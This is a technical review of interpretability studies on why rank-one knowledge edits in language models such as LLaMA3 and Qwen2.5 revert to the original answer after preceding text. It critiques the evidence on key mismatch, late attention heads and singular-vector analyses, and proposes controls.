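IS(l) = −log P_LL(o* | h(l))

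Here h(l) is the vector at the last subject token, and P_LL is the probability that the logit lens assigns to the new answer, o*. A lower probability gives a higher score. With natural logarithms, a probability of 0.0001 gives a score of 9.21, and half that probability gives 9.90. The score fell gradually through the layers, but in about layers 5 to 15 of LLaMA3-8B-Instruct it was higher with the preceding text than without it.

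In the run with the preceding text, the old answer (o) ranked below the edited answer (o*) in logit-lens probability at the last subject token throughout the early layers. The vector at this token affects reversion, but this test found negligible accumulation of the old answer there.

Ranking the new answer above the old one at the last subject token doesn't show that the old answer is absent. After an edit that moves the Eiffel Tower to Rome, "Paris" can rank below "Rome" at "Tower" and still rank far higher than it would for a building in another city. The comparison also covers only the run that includes the preceding text, so it doesn't show whether that text raised the old answer's rank.

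The inhibition score also lacks a control. Logit-lens probabilities sum to 1 over the vocabulary, so if a passage about Toronto makes "Ontario" more probable at the subject token, the probability of "London" can fall even though the edit adds as much as before. Measuring the same score in the unedited model would have distinguished a general effect of the passage from a weakening of the edit.

### How earlier text could weaken the edit

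The new answer may fail to build up because the preceding text moves the key at the subject token. If this lowers the multiplier α(k) in the edit formula below 1, the matrix adds less of the new answer and keeps more of its old output. This explanation is an inference from the formula and later measurements, because Xie and colleagues did not measure what the edit writes.

A rough calculation shows how large the fall would have to be. Suppose that Paris leads Rome by 4 logits before the edit, and that the full write gives Rome a lead of 4. The write is then worth 8 logits. If its effect on the output is linear, Rome's lead is

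8α − 4

so Paris returns once α falls below 0.5. If the preceding text also adds 2 logits to Paris by some other route, the lead becomes 8α − 6, and Paris already returns when α falls below 0.75. A weaker write and outside support for the old answer can therefore produce a reversion together that neither would produce alone.

*Keys to Robust Edits* (Yan, Wang et al., 2024) derives a similar condition, assuming for simplicity that a single attention layer connects the edited module to the prediction. Every key the subject produces must be close enough to k*, in the weighting by C⁻¹, for the write to overcome the old answer's lead. A larger write would work for more distant keys but would also affect other subjects more. In the paper's search of Wikipedia text, one of the keys closest to Michael Jordan's came from a passage about Kobe Bryant.

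Editing methods average k* over 50 random openings of only 2 to 10 tokens, as *A Unified Framework for Model Editing* describes, while an encyclopedia summary is usually much longer. According to *Rebuilding ROME* (2024), the original ROME program also mixes two kinds of key in its update formula and averages only one of them over openings. The corrected version, r-ROME, uses the averaged key consistently, but the old answer still returned. In LLaMA3-8B-Instruct, Xie and colleagues found the old answer on 64.39% of the CounterFact probes with repetition for r-ROME and 61.74% for ROME. On the probes with questions, they found it on 40.48% for r-ROME and 38.37% for ROME.

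### Measurements of the key

Yan and colleagues measured how far keys move in LLaMA-2, using 100 CounterFact facts. They added 512 tokens of unrelated Wikipedia text to the prompt and computed a normalised form of (k*)ᵀC⁻¹k, the quantity in the numerator of α. It fell from 1.0 to between 0.2 and 0.9. Rephrasing the subject's name, for example as "Republic of Slovenia" instead of "Slovenia", reduced it to below 0.4 in most cases, sometimes to the level of a random key.

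Huang, Lei and colleagues (2024), in *See the Unseen*, infer instead that context shifts the keys of subject tokens only slightly in GPT-2 XL and GPT-J. They compared keys at the last subject token between each editing prompt and its paraphrases, many of which begin with an unrelated sentence. Most coordinates changed very little, and the changes clustered symmetrically around zero. At a control token just before the subject, the distribution of changes was much more lopsided in GPT-2 XL.

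The two findings are compatible, because Huang and colleagues pooled the changes in individual coordinates while Yan and colleagues measured the whole vector with the weighting that the edit uses. A key has thousands of coordinates, so many small changes can add up. The effect of a change also depends on its direction. In the two-dimensional example from the first section, with C = diag(4, 1) and k* = (1, 1), lowering the first coordinate by 0.3 reduces α to 0.94, whereas lowering the second by the same amount reduces it to 0.76. *On the Limitations of Rank-One Model Editing in Answering Multi-hop Questions* (2026) computed cosine similarities between the keys of original and rephrased prompts for 500 edits at layers 5 to 25. Cosine similarity omits this weighting, so these values are only a rough guide to how much of the write remains.

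Baser, Yeo and colleagues (2026), in *The Truth Beneath the Tokens*, measured the write directly for a different kind of preceding input, a learned prefix. The prefix reduced the write by 64% to 87%, but the reduction was about the same whether or not the old answer returned.

### How much a changed key explains

Most edits appear to tolerate a considerable loss of key similarity, as the calculation with Paris and Rome suggests. In Yan and colleagues' test of 400 facts in LLaMA2-7B, long unrelated text reduced the share of ROME edits whose new answer was the most probable one only from 100% to 89.8%, while rephrased subjects reduced it to 61.0%. If a changed key were the main cause of reversion, the unrelated text should have done much more damage.

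Yan and colleagues also trained an adapter, a small added module, to move a subject's various keys towards k* before the edited matrix processes them. For ROME, this raised success with rephrased subjects from 61.0% to 88.0%, which is good evidence that mismatched keys had caused many of those failures. But with long preceding text, success rose only from 89.8% to 91.7%. Either the adapter did not fully correct the keys in that case, or most of the remaining failures had another cause.

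The content of the preceding text also matters. In *Context-Robust Knowledge Editing for Language Models*, Park, Choi and colleagues (2025) placed sentences of at most 20 words before the prompt, each built around a particular word. If the edit changes Michael Jordan's sport from basketball to soccer, the sentence might mention basketball or something related, such as the basketball federation FIBA. The table gives the percentage of successful edits in Llama-3-8B-Instruct, with 1,000 edits per method. CoRE is their variant of MEMIT.

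| Word in the preceding sentence | MEMIT | CoRE |
|---|---|---|
| No preceding sentence | 90.9 | 92.4 |
| New answer | 93.6 | 95.1 |
| Subject | 86.4 | 89.0 |
| Word linked to the subject | 82.2 | 89.0 |
| Word linked to the old answer | 72.7 | 83.1 |
| Old answer | 46.4 | 55.4 |

The figures overstate reversion somewhat, because an edit counted as successful only if the output, up to 50 tokens long, contained the new answer and not the old one. An output that answered "soccer" and later mentioned basketball therefore counted as a failure. But the same rule applied to every row, and the differences between rows are large.

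All of these sentences can change the key, but a sentence with the old answer halved MEMIT's success, while one with the new answer did not reduce it. In a separate test on outputs of 10 tokens, MEMIT's success was 92.4% with random sentences and 86.5% with sentences built around words linked to the old answer. When the sentences came from the user in a chat, these figures were 87.4% and 73.9%.

Key mismatch could explain this pattern if text about the old answer moves the key further from k* than other text does. Park and colleagues did not measure whether it does. If it does not, the old answer's logit must rise for another reason, as with the extra 2 logits for Paris in the calculation above.

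Another of their measurements does fit the key explanation. They compared the vectors that the model produces for the same fact after different preceding sentences, and found that these vectors differed more after a MEMIT edit than before it. The formula predicts such an effect. For two keys k₁ and k₂, the unedited outputs differ by W(k₁ − k₂), and a ROME edit adds

(α(k₁) − α(k₂)) · (v* − Wk*)

to that difference. If one context receives the full write and another receives half of it, the outputs usually move apart. CoRE computes the edit with more varied preceding texts and penalises differences of this kind. It made edits more robust, as the table shows, but with the old answer in the preceding sentence it still failed in 44.6% of cases.

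### What the logit lens can miss at this token

The claim that little of the old answer accumulates at the subject depends on the logit lens, which is least reliable in early layers. When *How Do LLMs Use Their Depth?* (2025) applied the lens to early layers, most of the top-ranked words were not among the thousand most frequent tokens. This is probably because the vocabulary contains tens of thousands of less frequent tokens, so a lens producing near-random output would mostly pick those. *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens* (2023) reports that the lens favours some words over others until nearly the last layer of GPT-Neo-2.7B. In two other models, BLOOM and OPT 125M, the lens's top word in more than half of the layers was often the input token.

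Enrichment ends early, so much of what the model needs for recall is present at a depth where the logit lens works poorly. Yan and colleagues' derivation suggests a further problem, because it depends on how strongly the subject vector favours each answer after an attention module has transformed it, and the logit lens leaves out that transformation.

The tuned lens adds a learned linear correction for each layer, trained to match the model's final output. It reads early layers better, but it would not establish whether the original fact survives there. As *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) points out, the lens is designed to reveal what the model is likely to predict rather than what it is computing. At "Tower", the next word is typically something like "is", so a lens trained on that prediction is unlikely to bring out either Paris or Rome.

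A probe, a small classifier trained on internal vectors, could test for the old answer more directly, but the existing probes of edited models use vectors from other positions. In *Believe It or Not*, Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025) trained probes to tell true statements from false ones in edited versions of Llama 3.3 70B, including versions edited with AlphaEdit. The probes used the final token of a question with its answer attached, at layer 35. At that point the model has already processed the relation and the proposed answer, so the result provides little evidence about what the subject vector contained. *Has this Fact been Edited?* (2024) found that vectors at the last token of the prompt differ between edited and unedited facts. This difference can be used to detect an edit, but not to determine whether the old answer survives at the subject.

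Hernandez, Li and Andreas (2023), in *Inspecting and Editing Knowledge Representations in Language Models*, developed a method closer to what is needed, which learns to turn a statement about an entity into a vector. It then compares that vector with the model's representation of the entity to identify the properties the model attributes to it. After a Paris-to-Rome edit, this method could measure how well the vector at "Tower" matches each city, with and without the preceding text, and compare both results with those from the unedited model.

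## Late attention heads that bring back the old answer

A weaker edit write at the subject token can explain why the new answer becomes less likely, but not where the old answer comes from. Xie and colleagues found little sign of the old answer at that token, so they looked for it at the final position. Their second claim is that attention modules in later layers bring information about the old answer to the final position and so cause the reversion. They tested this in stages, first on the whole vector at the final position, then on single modules, then on heads, and finally on directions within a head's output.

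### The reversal of the residual stream

Xie and colleagues first repeated the patching experiment at the final position, such as "is" in "The President of the United States is". They again copied vectors from the run with the preceding text into the run with the plain question. Patches in the later layers made the old answer more probable than the new one, which they call the reversal of the residual stream.

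Part of the result, the reversal in the very last layers, was certain in advance. The model computes its prediction only from the final position's vector after the last layer, so a patch at that point must reproduce the other run's output exactly. The researchers had selected their probes for returning the old answer.

A patch at a somewhat lower layer still copies everything the earlier layers have added to the vector, as Heimersheim and Nanda (2024) stress in *How to use and interpret activation patching*. Meng and colleagues likewise called strong effects at the last token in late layers unsurprising. For example, a patch at layer 28 could carry over an answer, Biden or Trump, that the model had already computed by layer 20. The experiment can show by which layer the vector contains enough information to determine the answer, but not which module put that information there.

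Copying only part of the vector would be more informative. In *Controllable Context Sensitivity and the Knob Behind It*, Minder, Du and colleagues (2024) studied how models choose between an answer in the prompt and one from memory. They copied only the attention outputs at the last token from one run into another, and searched for a range of layers where this made the first run's answer readable in the residual stream. They then looked for later attention layers that suppressed this answer and patched those too. The same method could test whether late attention outputs are enough to bring back the old answer in an edited model, whereas Xie and colleagues tested only the effect of removing those outputs.

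### Attention and MLP modules compared

To find the modules responsible, Xie and colleagues applied the logit lens at the final position to the input and output of each MLP module and each attention output matrix. In every MLP module, the old answer had a lower probability in the output than in the input. In some late attention modules, such as the one in layer 27 of LLaMA3-8B-Instruct after ROME edits, it had a much higher probability in the output. They concluded that attention probably drives the reversal.

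The contrast is weaker than it looks, because "input" means something different in each case. The input to an MLP module is the normalised residual stream, which includes the contributions of all earlier modules, whereas its output is a single contribution. Suppose the vocabulary consists of only Paris, the old answer, and Rome, and the residual stream gives them logits of 3 and 1, so Paris has a probability of 88%. An MLP module then adds 1 to Paris and nothing to Rome. On its own, this output gives Paris a probability of 73%. But the sum has logits of 4 and 1, which raises Paris to 95%. The module has made the old answer more likely, even though its output alone gives Paris a lower probability than its input did.

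For attention, the input is the vector of the heads' results before the output matrix W_O converts them into the coordinates of the residual stream. The logit lens only makes sense in those coordinates, so it is unlikely to reveal any answer in this input. Almost any attention module that writes the old answer will therefore seem to raise it sharply.

The reading of the attention output does not have this problem, and it supports the claim that some late attention modules write the old answer. The claim that MLP modules do not help is unsupported. Direct logit attribution would have treated both kinds of module alike. Late attention also normally writes the answer, so the pattern is not specific to reversion. In unedited GPT-2, Geva and colleagues found the eventual answer at the top of attention updates more often than at the top of MLP updates.

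Xie and colleagues then set the outputs of the critical late attention modules to zero in the run with the preceding text, recorded the vectors again and repeated the patching. The old answer no longer overtook the new one. This intervention is better evidence than the logit lens readings because it shows that the reversal depends on what these modules output.

However, an attention module in LLaMA3-8B-Instruct has 32 heads, and zeroing the module removes all their contributions at that layer. The study has no comparison in which other late attention modules were zeroed, so it is unclear whether the reversal depends on layer 27 in particular or would also disappear after similar damage elsewhere.

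### Heads that write the old answer

To get from modules to heads, Xie and colleagues defined the latent original probability of a head, or LOPH:

LOPH = P_LL(o | W_O x)

Here x is the head's input to the output matrix at the final position, W_O is this head's part of that matrix, and P_LL is the logit lens probability. A LOPH of 0.4 means that the head's output, if treated as the model's final vector, would give the old answer a probability of 40%.

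They then set all heads with a LOPH above 0.1 to zero at the same time, in the run with the preceding text. They chose this threshold because a higher one might miss important heads and a lower one might include irrelevant ones. The table shows the average probability of each answer, in per cent, before and after the ablation.

| Model | Edit | Old answer before | Old answer after | New answer before | New answer after |
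|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA3-8B-Instruct | ROME | 57.17 | 35.58 | 16.49 | 20.71 |
| LLaMA3-8B-Instruct | MEMIT | 56.90 | 37.36 | 15.68 | 18.38 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | ROME | 57.83 | 36.52 | 11.84 | 17.57 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | MEMIT | 57.54 | 32.40 | 12.21 | 26.08 |
| Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct | ROME | 55.71 | 39.99 | 13.99 | 21.40 |
| Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct | MEMIT | 55.03 | 37.25 | 13.79 | 22.24 |

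The old answer lost between 28% and 44% of its probability, but on average it remained more probable than the new one in all six cases. In LLaMA3-8B-Instruct with ROME, it went from about 3.5 times as probable as the new answer to 1.7 times. It lost 21.6 percentage points there, of which the new answer gained only 4.2. The other 17 or so went to other words, so the ablation disrupted the old answer much more than it restored the edit. In Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct with MEMIT, the new answer gained more than half of what the old answer lost.

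Many of the same heads turn up after both ROME and MEMIT edits. In LLaMA3-8B-Instruct, the researchers examined six heads after ROME edits: L23H27 (layer 23, head 27), L24H3, L27H20, L30H29, L31H6 and L31H7. All except L30H29 appear again after MEMIT edits. Eight of the ten heads they examined in Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct also appear under both methods. This overlap makes sense because neither method changes the attention heads. It also suggests that each head writes the old answer for many unrelated facts. A head could do this by storing associations for many subjects in its weights, or by passing on answers that it reads elsewhere, including from the preceding text.

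When Xie and colleagues raised the LOPH threshold from 0.1 to 0.3, the results for ROME edits in LLaMA3-8B-Instruct barely changed, with the old answer falling by 19.6 points instead of 21.6. The fall shrank from 21.3 points to 9.0 in Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and from 15.7 to 5.6 in Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct. So the effect is concentrated in a few strong heads in the LLaMA model, while much of it in the Qwen models comes from heads with a LOPH between 0.1 and 0.3.

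### What the head ablation leaves open

The old answer's remaining probability could come from several sources. Heads below the threshold may each add a little, as in the additive account of recall by Chughtai and colleagues. A head could also help the old answer by lowering the new one, which LOPH would not detect because it measures only how strongly a head's output points to the old answer. MLP modules may also contribute, since the earlier comparison did not rule them out.

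Other components may also have compensated for the missing heads. In factual recall, *The Hydra Effect* (2023) found that knocking out one attention layer causes another to increase its contribution. According to Heimersheim and Nanda, this made up for about 70% of what was lost. *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (2024) reports similar but imperfect compensation for many late heads in Pythia-1B. Such compensation could hide part of the effect of L23H27 or L24H3. It can hide much less of the effect of L31H6 and L31H7, because only the MLP module of layer 31, the last layer, comes after them.

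Zeroing a head can also overstate its role in bringing back the old answer. As *Thinking Sparks!* (2025) explains, zeroing removes both the head's average output and its response to the particular prompt. A large effect therefore shows that the model needs the head, but the reason may be unrelated to the fact. Mean ablation avoids part of this problem by replacing the head's output with its average over many prompts. General damage to the model is a real possibility in LLaMA3-8B-Instruct, where most of the lost probability went to neither answer.

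Results from other tasks suggest that the problem may be modest. *Compressed Sensing for Capability Localization in Large Language Models* (2026) identified the five heads in Llama-3.1-8B that mattered most for GSM8K, a set of school math problems. Zeroing them reduced the score by about 41% and mean ablation by 36%, while zeroing five random heads reduced it by only 6%. Xie and colleagues report no random-head control. Late heads affect the output more directly than early ones, so the fairest control would use random heads from the same layers as the selected heads, as *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?* (2025) did. Random heads would probably have had a much smaller effect on the old answer, but this is a guess based on a different task.

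A more revealing control would zero the same heads while the edited model answers the plain question. If the new answer then fell by as much as the old one did here, L27H20 and the others would just be heads that write whichever answer the model is about to give. This is quite possible, because *One Mask to Rule Them All* (2026) and *The Anatomy of an Edit* (2026) both attribute much of the new answer's advantage to attention in the middle and later layers.

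### Directions within a head's output

Xie and colleagues then looked for the part of a head's output that carries the old answer. They used singular value decomposition, which splits a matrix into a sum of simple pieces. For one head's part of the output matrix,

W_O = Σᵢ σᵢ uᵢ vᵢᵀ

Each vᵢ is a direction in the head's input and each uᵢ, called a left singular vector, is a direction in its output. The number σᵢ says how strongly the matrix connects the two. For an input x, the head's output z is

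z = W_O x = Σᵢ λᵢ uᵢ, where λᵢ = σᵢ (vᵢᵀx)

The vectors uᵢ depend only on the weights, so they are the same for every prompt. The prompt affects only the coefficients λᵢ. A head in these models has 128 input dimensions, so its output is a sum of at most 128 such terms.

To select the important terms, the researchers set one coefficient at a time to zero and measured how far the old answer's probability in the head's output fell:

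P_LL(o | z) − P_LL(o | z without term i)

They ranked the terms by this difference and kept the top 5% or 10% (about 6 or 13 vectors). The selection varies between probes because both z and the old answer do. They then added up the kept terms and applied the logit lens to the sum. The decoding success rate is the share of probes for which a given answer is among the K highest-ranked tokens. This table gives the rates, in per cent, for LLaMA3-8B-Instruct after ROME edits, with 10% of the vectors and K = 5.

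| Head | Old answer | New answer |
|---|---|---|
| L23H27 | 9.85 | 0.00 |
| L24H3 | 62.88 | 4.55 |
| L27H20 | 71.97 | 3.79 |
| L30H29 | 16.67 | 2.27 |
| L31H6 | 73.48 | 1.52 |
| L31H7 | 71.97 | 3.03 |

After MEMIT edits, the rate for the old answer at L27H20 was lower, at 47.27%, but the rate for the new answer was only 0.91%. The Qwen models showed the same kind of gap. At L23H11 in Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, for example, the rates after ROME edits were 59.86% for the old answer and 0% for the new one. Xie and colleagues conclude from such gaps that specific left singular vectors encode the original knowledge.

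### Why the comparison is circular

The researchers selected the vectors because they supported the old answer, and then found that the vectors decoded to the old answer more often than to the new one. Some gap of this kind would appear even in a head that favoured neither. Suppose a head's output has six terms, which contribute the following amounts to the logits of Paris and Rome:

| Term | Paris | Rome |
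|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 0 |
| 2 | 2 | −1 |
| 3 | 0 | 3 |
| 4 | −1 | 2 |
| 5 | −2 | −2 |
| 6 | −2 | −2 |
| Sum | 0 | 0 |

The complete output favours neither city. Keeping only terms 1 and 2, which help Paris most, gives Paris 5 and Rome −1. Keeping only terms 3 and 4, which help Rome most, gives the opposite result. Xie and colleagues report only the first kind of selection.

Statisticians call this problem circular analysis or double dipping. *Ten common statistical mistakes to watch out for* describes it as using the same data to choose what to test and then to test it. *The case for formal methodology in scientific reform* argues that reusing data isn't always a mistake. It quotes an earlier definition that limits the problem to tests whose result depends on the selection rule even when there is no real effect. The decoding rates meet this definition because the selection rule favors support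 for the old answer and the rates then measure that support. The heads had also been selected earlier for writing the old answer.

Selection can't fully explain the high rates at L27H20 and the two heads in layer 31, because the same procedure produced rates of only about 10% at L23H27 and 17% at L30H29. The high rates must also reflect something about the heads themselves. But the researchers already knew from LOPH that these heads wrote the old answer. The main new information from the decoding rates is that a small share of the vectors is enough to reproduce it. At L27H20, doubling the share from 10% to 20% raised the rate only from 71.97% to 76.52%.

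The simplest fair control would select vectors for the new answer by the same rule and measure how often they decode to the new answer. If that rate came close to 72% at L27H20, the reported gap would come from the selection rule. If it stayed near 4%, the head would contain much more support for the old answer. A second control would keep the same number of random vectors from the same head, with coefficients of similar size, to show how often so few vectors reproduce the head's main output by chance.

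It would also help to select vectors for an unrelated word of the same type, such as Madrid after a Paris-to-Rome edit. If these often decoded to Madrid, the method could find almost any city in the head. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) recommends similar tests, in which researchers run the full analysis on a system that lacks the supposed mechanism. Its title refers to a brain-scanning study in which a standard analysis found apparent responses to social emotions in a dead salmon. The paper also cites work in which interpretability methods gave plausible explanations of neural networks with random weights.

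Separating selection from testing would address the circularity. The researchers could choose the vectors for Toronto with an encyclopedia passage before the prompt about CTV, then measure the decoding rate with a question before it instead. The coefficients in the second run would be new data. Even if the test succeeded, it would not show whether Toronto came from the head's weights or from the text.

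### Removing the selected vectors

The last test in the chain removed the selected vectors from the heads' outputs while the edited model processed the preceding text and the prompt. Xie and colleagues report these average probabilities, in per cent, for LLaMA3-8B-Instruct after ROME edits:

| Share of vectors removed | Old answer | New answer |
|---|---|---|
| None | 61.41 | 16.12 |
| 5% | 52.80 | 20.48 |
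| 10% | 48.64 | 22.65 |
| 15% | 45.45 | 24.21 |
| 20% | 43.41 | 25.11 |

Across the three models and both editing methods, removing 10% of the vectors lowered the old answer by 8 to 13 points and raised the new one by 5 to 8. The old answer fell similarly in models trained to forget a topic.

This test is less circular than the decoding rates, because the final output could have stayed the same if later modules had compensated or the heads' contributions had been too small to matter. But only one MLP module and the final normalisation separate the outputs of L31H6 and L31H7 from the scores, so removing terms that favour the old answer from these heads is almost certain to lower that answer's score. The direction of the change is weak evidence, and its size is more informative.

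When the researchers removed 10% of the vectors, the new answer gained about half of what the old answer lost, compared with a fifth when they zeroed whole heads. This suggests that the selected vectors affect the balance between the two answers more specifically than the whole heads do. The comparison is only approximate, because the old answer started at 61.41% in one experiment and 57.17% in the other, so they probably used different sets of probes. Even with 20% of the vectors removed, the old answer stayed well ahead of the new one.

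Here, too, the study lacks a comparison with random vectors. Replacing the coefficients would also be more precise than zeroing them. *Beyond Components* (2025) replaced the coefficient of each gender-related singular direction with its average for the opposite gender and amplified the direction, which changed the pronouns the model predicted. In an edited model, researchers could give each selected vector the coefficient it has when the model reads the plain question. This would remove only what the preceding text had changed and leave the head's ordinary output in place.

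### From writing an answer to holding a fact

Even with all these controls, the tests would show that the heads write the old answer and that the reversion partly depends on them, but not whether the heads hold the original fact. In *Necessary, Decodable and Reversible, Yet Not Transferable*, Quirke (2026) examined this kind of inference in three models, including LLaMA3-8B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. Quirke first identified heads that a task depended on and whose outputs contained readable information about the task, then moved those outputs into other prompts to see whether the information transferred.

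In one case, five heads in Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct mattered for adding and subtracting clock times. After ablation, restoring the leading head's output at the prompt tokens repaired 82% of the damage. That output carried general information about the prompt and nothing specific to addition. When Quirke moved it from an addition prompt into a subtraction prompt, the log-probability of the addition prompt's answer rose by 1.209. A control transfer between prompts that required the same operation raised the corresponding score by 1.338, so the first increase is not evidence that the head transferred the operation.

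Quirke's transfer tests covered arithmetic, comparisons, dates and times, so they do not show that heads involved in factual recall behave the same way. Researchers could run a similar test on a model edited to place the Eiffel Tower in Rome instead of Paris. They could take the output of head L27H20 from a run in which "Paris" has returned and insert it while the model answers the plain question about the tower. For comparison, they could insert the head's output from a prompt about the Louvre, whose answer is also Paris. If both outputs brought back "Paris" equally well, the head's output would carry the city's name without any particular link to the tower.

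## Late attention as the carrier of the new answer

Xie and colleagues studied edited models that had already returned to the old answer, and looked for late heads that write it. When an edit works as intended, late attention appears to write the new answer instead. On this rival account, the network still encodes the old fact, but the edit succeeds because it gives late attention a stronger signal for the new answer at the last subject token.

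An early example comes from *Knowledge Circuits in Pretrained Transformers* (2024), which compared one attention head before and after a ROME edit. Before the edit, head L15H3 attended to the word "controller" in the prompt and wrote "controller" at the final position. Afterwards it wrote "Intel", the answer the edit had added at the subject. ROME does not change attention heads, so the difference came from what the head read. The paper suggests that edits "may not alter the storage but merely add signals". This case cannot test whether edits leave the storage unaltered, because the edit supplied a correct answer the model had not known.

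### Heads that attend too much to the edited subject

Wang, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *Revealing and Mitigating Over-Attention in Knowledge Editing*, studied a side effect of editing. After ROME edits GPT-J to place the Eiffel Tower in New York, the model tends to place other landmarks there too if the prompt mentions the tower. They used 1,683 facts and two kinds of prompt. One kind was about an unrelated property of the edited subject, as in "The color of Eiffel Tower is". The other stated the edited fact and then turned to a different subject, as in "Eiffel Tower is located in New York. The Louvre Museum is located in".

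To find the source of the errors, researchers copied module outputs from the edited model into the unedited one, six layers at a time. On prompts like the one about the Louvre, the whole edit lowered the correct answer's probability by 5.3 percentage points. Copying MLP outputs from around the edited layer lowered it by up to 4.6 points, and copying attention outputs at the final position, in middle and upper layers, lowered it by up to 3.7 points. Much of the edit's damage to the prediction therefore passes through late attention.

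Wang and colleagues then measured how much each head's attention weights at the final position changed after the edit. They computed the KL divergence (a measure of how much two probability distributions differ) between the weights before and after, and summed it over all heads and layers. This total, which they call attention drift, correlated with the probability of the edited answer at 0.49 on the prompts about other subjects and 0.62 on those about unrelated properties.

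They attribute most of the problem to a few heads that attend too much to the last subject token. The largest change in any head's weight on that token, taken layer by layer, gave correlations of 0.55 and 0.53. Changes in the weights on all other tokens gave 0.49 and 0.42, so the subject token seems to matter most. The evidence that a few heads are responsible is thin, because adding up the changes on the subject token over all heads gave 0.43 and 0.50. For the unrelated properties, that 0.50 is nearly as high as the 0.53 from the largest change alone.

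An intervention that copied attention weights from the unedited model into ten consecutive layers of the edited one gave stronger evidence. The edited answer's probability fell by 54.0% in one test and 89.6% in the other. Replacing only the weight that the final position places on the last subject token had an effect of similar size. The edited vector at that token stayed the same, so the errors depended on how strongly the heads attended to it.

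### Limiting the attention

Wang and colleagues next added a penalty to the search for v*, the value that an edit stores. The penalty applies to any head whose attention weight on the last subject token rises above the highest such weight in the same layer of the unedited model. It keeps that head's attention weights close to their values before the edit. The table shows the results for ROME, in per cent. In the last two columns, a case counts as correct if the true answer is more probable than the edited one.

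| Model | Efficacy | Paraphrase score | Unrelated properties correct | Other subjects correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-J, unedited | 20.9 | 17.7 | 79.7 | 62.0 |
| GPT-J, ROME | 99.9 | 99.6 | 11.9 | 30.4 |
| GPT-J, ROME with penalty | 99.8 | 96.4 | 27.8 | 49.4 |
| Llama3-8B, unedited | 9.4 | 9.5 | 92.7 | 64.3 |
| Llama3-8B, ROME | 99.9 | 99.5 | 29.4 | 52.2 |
| Llama3-8B, ROME with penalty | 99.8 | 96.9 | 47.7 | 58.5 |

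The penalty removed part of the side effect and hardly affected the edited prompt, where the new answer's average probability in GPT-J was 99.4% without the penalty and 99.3% with it. On paraphrases, the average probability fell from 76.9% to 53.7%. Extreme attention to the subject is therefore not necessary for the prompt that ROME optimises, but it seems to help the edit carry over to other wordings.

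ROME's search for v* can make "New York" more probable by finding a vector that the attention heads convert into "New York", or one that they attend to more. In a test with 100 edits to GPT-2 XL, Wang and colleagues kept the search from optimizing for more attention by blocking gradients through the attention weights. For about half the facts, the new answer still reached a probability above 95%. For the rest, the edit succeeded in 71.4% of cases, compared with 98.4% for ordinary ROME.

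Some gap between the two groups was inevitable, because the researchers had sorted the facts by how well the restricted edits worked. The more useful result is that so many facts did not need the extra attention. Ordinary ROME also tended to change the attention weights more for facts that were harder to edit under the restriction, with a correlation of 0.75.

### How extra attention could hide an old answer

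These experiments concern wrong answers to other questions, so they do not measure what happens to the original fact, but they suggest how an edit could succeed without removing it. For example, after an edit from Paris to Rome, the vector at "Tower" might still contain some support for Paris alongside the support for Rome that the edit added. Suppose a late head with an attention weight of 1 would convert this vector into 4 logits for Paris and 6 for Rome, while the rest of the network favours Paris by 1 logit.

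| Head's weight on "Tower" | Paris from the head | Rome from the head | Overall result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 1.2 | 1.8 | Paris leads by 0.4 |
| 0.6 | 2.4 | 3.6 | Rome leads by 0.2 |

Doubling the attention weight on the subject changes the answer, even though no component's support for Paris falls and the head's own support for Paris doubles. Attention to the subject amplifies the lead of whichever answer is stronger in the subject's vector, so the edit must still make Rome stronger than Paris there. The extra attention can then help Rome overcome the support that other components add for Paris.

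### One mask for many edits

Holmov, Youssef and colleagues tested a broader version of this idea in *One Mask to Rule Them All*. They asked whether edits to different facts all depend on the same part of the edited matrix. Let Ŵ be the matrix after an edit. A binary mask K is a matrix of the same size that contains only ones and zeros, and the masked model uses

Ŵ ⊙ K

where ⊙ means multiplication entry by entry. Wherever K contains a zero, the masked model loses that weight entirely, including the part that was there before the edit.

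Each edit in the training set had its own matrix Ŵ, but all edits shared one mask. During training, the mask's entries could take any value between 0 and 1 so that gradient descent could adjust them. The researchers rounded them to 0 or 1 afterwards. All other weights stayed fixed. Training minimized a loss with three terms.

The restoration term compares the two answers in the masked model:

L_R = −[log P(o) − log P(o*)]

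Training pushes it to −3 or below. At −3, the original answer is e³, or about 20, times as probable as the new one. The sparsity term L_S is the share of entries that the mask sets to zero, with a penalty for anything above 10%. The last term, L_KL, is the KL divergence between the outputs of the unedited and masked models. It discourages masks that reverse the edit by damaging the model in general. Together they give

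L = β L_KL + max(0, L_S − 0.1) + max(0, L_R + 3)

where β sets how much the KL divergence counts. The other two terms vanish once the mask meets their targets.

The masks must be tested on new facts, because the loss directly rewards restoring the original answers on the training facts. For ROME, Holmov and colleagues trained the masks on 3,000 edits from ten CounterFact relations and tested them on 1,700 other edits from the same relations. They also applied two of the masks, without further training, to 1,000 edits from ten relations absent from the training set. The table gives the results for ROME, in per cent. An edit counts as reversed if o is more probable than o*.

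| Model | Weights pruned | Held-out edits reversed | Top word matches the unedited model | Edits reversed in new relations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 XL | 10.0 | 82 | 77 | 77 |
| LLaMA-3.2 3B | 10.0 | 79 | 72 | 59 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 15.3 | 68 | 66 | – |

Without the mask, the original answer was more probable than the new one in fewer than 2% of cases in all three models. The masks' effect did not come from general damage to the models. In GPT-2 XL, the average ROME edit raised perplexity, a measure of how poorly a model predicts ordinary text, from 17.8 to 44.5, and the mask lowered it to 25.7. In LLaMA-3.2, the mask raised perplexity slightly, from 9.6 to 10.1.

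MEMIT gave similar results. The researchers edited 1,000 facts at once and trained a mask on only the last edited layer. Pruning 4.5% to 8.8% of that layer's weights reversed 70% to 78% of new edits, depending on the model. This is surprising because MEMIT spreads each change over several layers, though the last layer supplies whatever part of the change remains.

The 82% for GPT-2 XL may be close to the highest possible score, because unedited models do not always give the true answer in CounterFact a higher probability than the false one. In Wang and colleagues' data, the unedited GPT-J gave the false answer the higher probability in 21% of cases, so even a perfect reversal would not score 100%.

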